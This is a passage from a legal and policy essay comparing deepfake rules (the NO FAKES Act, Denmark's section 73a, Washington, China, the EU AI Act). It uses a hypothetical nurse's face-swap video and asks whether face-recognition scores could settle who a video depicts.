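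Its penalty for false notices improves on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which has no specific penalty for them. A person who knowingly misrepresents the facts owes at least $25,000 for each notice, and failing to consider in good faith whether an exception applies counts as a knowing misrepresentation. The senator's office would therefore have to consider satire before sending a notice. But the comedian would have to sue to collect, and could lose if the office had considered the exception and reached the wrong conclusion. Accepting electronic signatures and setting a deadline for restoring videos would answer much of the criticism without weakening the nurse's claim, since she could still sue during the wait.

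The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026). Mitch Glazier of the RIAA, the American record companies' association, supported it. Record companies have a particular interest because the bill lets them sue over replicas of artists signed exclusively to them. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports that the Republican senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised concerns about free speech at the meeting, and that the Democrat Alex Padilla noted the obligations on digital platforms.

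Cruz then blocked the bill on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which relied on a Politico report. One senator can do this when a sponsor tries to pass a bill by unanimous consent, which avoids a debate and a recorded vote. Raw Story describes a long-running quarrel between Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Blackburn over how to regulate AI.

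Cruz objected again on 17 November. The bill can still pass despite his objections, but its supporters must find time for an ordinary debate, which usually takes 60 votes to end. They have little time left, because this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and unfinished bills lapse with it. If the bill passes, it will take effect 180 days after enactment and will not apply to anything people did before it became law.

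### Denmark's section 73a

Denmark's shorter proposal would add a section 73a to the Copyright Act. It would forbid people to make a realistic, digitally generated imitation of someone's personal physical characteristics, including their face and voice, available to the public without consent. A companion provision would protect artists' performances. The nurse could demand the video's removal and seek compensation. She would not need to be famous, or to prove that her colleague meant harm or that anyone believed the video.

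The word "realistic" excludes caricatures and most drawings, even when they are good likenesses. If the face swap had failed and the video showed a convincing stranger, it would be realistic without imitating the nurse. Section 73a would apply only if the video was realistic and also imitated her, much like the American combination of "highly realistic" and "readily identifiable". A label would probably not take the video outside the rule, because it doesn't make the face less lifelike.

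Protection would last for 50 years after a person's death, even if nobody had used their likeness commercially. The nurse's grandchildren could therefore object to a replica that would be lawful in the United States. Fifty years is long for a protection based on a person's place in other people's lives, since few people who knew them would still be alive at the end. The protection would also restrict films about ordinary people in recent history, whose heirs may be hard to find.

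The draft that the government published for consultation in July 2025 exempts imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche, or criticism of power or society. The exception doesn't cover misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or important interests. An absurd promise, such as a minister offering every voter a pony, would be safe. But a video in which a minister calmly announces that a named bank will freeze its accounts tomorrow might not be, even if its maker thought it was funny, because viewers could rush to withdraw their money. A label could help in such a case, since people are less likely to act on a video they know is a joke. The American bill has no equivalent limit on satire, except for sexually explicit conduct.

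Denmark's 2025 draft was due to take effect on 31 March 2026, but it had not become law by then. Under the Danish constitution, unfinished bills lapse at an election and at the end of each parliamentary year. Denmark held an election in March 2026, and the proposal returned to parliament in October, when the new parliamentary year began.

Putting the rule in the Copyright Act is controversial. Copyright rewards people for creating something, and nobody creates their own face. Authors can also usually sell their copyright, which makes it an awkward model for an interest as personal as one's appearance. Danish law already has other places for such a rule, including its protections for privacy and personal data. On this view, calling the nurse's claim copyright wrongly implies that the problem with the video is that her colleague copied her work.

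The argument in favour is mainly practical. Platforms have handled copyright complaints for decades and have staff and software for them. Moderators can also assess a claim that depends only on consent more easily than one about dignity or damaged reputation. Jakob Engel-Schmidt, the culture minister who proposed the law, described its aim in terms of people's right to their own body, voice and facial features, which are matters of personality rather than authorship.

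The American bill classifies its right as intellectual property for a similar reason, to avoid the immunity that Section 230 gives platforms. A legislature can also adopt copyright's enforcement without making the right fully tradable, as the bill does by forbidding a living person to sell it. The statute's name matters less to the nurse than whether she could lose control over the use of her face by signing a contract.

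### Rules already in force

Washington State, China and the European Union already regulate replicas, each starting from a different point.

**Washington** extended its personality rights law in June 2026 to cover a "forged digital likeness". This means a digitally created or altered depiction of an identifiable person that misrepresents their appearance, speech or conduct and is likely to deceive a reasonable person into thinking it is genuine. The last condition is a problem for the nurse because her colleague's label prevents the deception, so the video probably isn't a forged likeness. If a stranger cropped out the label and reposted the video, the new version could qualify.

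The NO FAKES Act, a U.S. Senate bill, might override part of Washington State's new protection if Congress passed it. The bill would displace state claims over replicas in films and other expressive works, except those that existed by 2 January 2025 and those under state laws on sexual or election-related replicas.

**China** requires consent before a replica is made. Since January 2023, companies that offer tools for editing faces or voices have had to prompt users to notify the person concerned and get that person's "separate consent", meaning consent to the particular use rather than to a general agreement. The nurse's colleague would have needed her permission before he made the video. But a company can prompt users without checking that the person consented. OpenAI relied on the same kind of unchecked assurance when it let Sora's users upload photographs of other people.

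China's Civil Code requires a person's consent before anyone makes, uses or publishes her portrait, with exceptions that include news reporting and personal study. Separate rules also require labels on synthetic content, but a label doesn't replace consent.

Article 50 of the **European Union**'s AI Act requires anyone who uses an AI system to produce a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. For evidently artistic or satirical works, a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work is enough. The duty began on 2 August 2026. It doesn't apply to personal, non-professional use, so the nurse's colleague did not have to label his video. An advertising agency that made the same video would have to label it, but this rule would not require the nurse's consent.

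She might have a stronger case under the GDPR, because the photograph of her that her colleague used is personal data. The regulation exempts purely household activities, but the EU's Court of Justice held in the *Lindqvist* case in 2003 that this kind of exemption doesn't cover publishing information on the internet for an unlimited audience.

### The same video under five rules

The table assumes that the nurse's video is recognisable, has a prominent label and makes no satirical point. The first two rows describe proposals.

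| Rule | What triggers it | Does the labelled video break it? | What if he left the label off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NO FAKES Act | Sharing without consent | Yes | No change |
| Danish section 73a | Sharing without consent | Probably | No change |
| Washington | Likely deception | Probably not | It could |
| China | Making without consent | Yes | He may break a labelling rule too |
| EU AI Act | Failing to disclose, if acting professionally | No | Still no, because he is a private user |

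If the colleague kept the video to himself, only the Chinese rules would still apply. A rule on making replicas fits the view that using somebody's face already needs permission, but it is hard to enforce against someone who makes them on a home computer. It places most of the duties on the companies that supply the tools, and he can avoid those companies by downloading a free program.

A rule on deception interferes least with speech and deals well with scams such as the Arup call. But it doesn't help someone who objects to being in the video at all, and its protection depends on a label that the next person to post the video can remove. For someone like the nurse, a rule on sharing seems the best compromise, because publication is when other people start to see and discuss her, and it leaves evidence she can show a court. Such a rule needs a reliable exception for satirists, and the NO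 FAKES Act's removal procedure makes its exception less reliable than it should be.

### Could an identity score prove who is in the video?

The colleague might reply that the woman in the video just looks a bit like the nurse. All five rules require some connection to a real person, but the American bill doesn't define "readily identifiable". California has used the same phrase for decades in its statute on the commercial use of people's likenesses. That statute's test for photographs is based on human viewers rather than face-recognition software. A person is readily identifiable if someone looking at the photograph with the naked eye can reasonably determine that it shows the person who is complaining.

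American courts have also accepted that people can be identifiable without a visible face, from cues that a face recogniser would not detect. In *Motschenbacher v. R.J. Reynolds* (1974), a cigarette advertisement showed a racing driver's car. His features were not visible, but viewers could identify him from the car's distinctive decorations. In *Newcombe v. Adolf Coors* (1998), a beer advertisement contained a drawing of an old baseball game, and a jury could find from the pitcher's stance that it depicted Don Newcombe.

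The NO FAKES Act might not cover as much as those decisions, because the replica has to be identifiable as a voice or visual likeness. In *White v. Samsung* (1992), an appeal court allowed the game-show presenter Vanna White to pursue a claim over a robot in a blonde wig beside a game board, though the court held that the robot was not her "likeness" under California's statute. Such a robot would probably not be a digital replica under the Act either. But when the face is a mediocre match, the nurse's uniform, her voice or a mention of her town may still show who it is meant to be.

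A legal match threshold, such as a rule that any video scoring above 0.4 depicts the nurse, would not reliably settle such arguments, because many other people could match the same face by chance. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, about 600 of Denmark's six million people would match a given face, as would about 34,000 of the roughly 340 million people in the United States. A bank can accept that rate because it compares a customer with one stored record. A court would hear from people who came forward because they saw a resemblance, so chance matches would be much more common among plaintiffs than among people picked at random.

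A threshold would also reject valid claims. Raters usually preferred GPT-Image's face swaps to MYSTIQUE's for likeness, yet GPT-Image's swaps scored only 0.414 on average, so a swap with that score would not legally count as depicting the person if the threshold were 0.5. The score would also depend on the recogniser and its version, so legislators would have to name a particular program in the law and amend the law when that program went out of date.

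Developers could then design around the legal limit by training a generator with one term that holds the identity score just below it and others that keep the face recognisable to people. NullSwap already trains with a term that lowers the score while the picture looks nearly the same. Tarollo and colleagues' system can make a picture that looks like Anna to a person but matches Berta on a recogniser. A rule based only on the score would give Berta, but not Anna, the right to object.

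An identity score is more useful as one piece of evidence among others. An expert could use several face recognisers of different designs to compare the video with many photographs of the nurse and of several thousand women of similar age and appearance, then report where she ranks for similarity. If she ranks first on all of them, coincidence is a poor explanation for the resemblance. The court should also hear from people who know her, who could watch the video without its caption and say whether they recognise anyone, and from others, who could try to pick her from a set of lookalikes, as witnesses do in a police line-up.

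Under the American bill, someone who publishes a replica isn't liable if the resemblance is "purely coincidental" and the person it resembles either has no public recognition or has a likeness without commercial value. The nurse fits that description, so her colleague has an incentive to claim that the resemblance is accidental. The exemption doesn't cover a film star, who could apparently sue over a generated face that resembled her by chance, provided the publisher knew that it was an unauthorised replica. Benn would say that such a face doesn't depict the star.

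A high score from a face recogniser can't by itself rule out an accidental resemblance, because some unrelated people look alike, but the file's history can. If the colleague's computer contains the nurse's staff photograph and a record of the face swapper loading it, the court has little need for the score.
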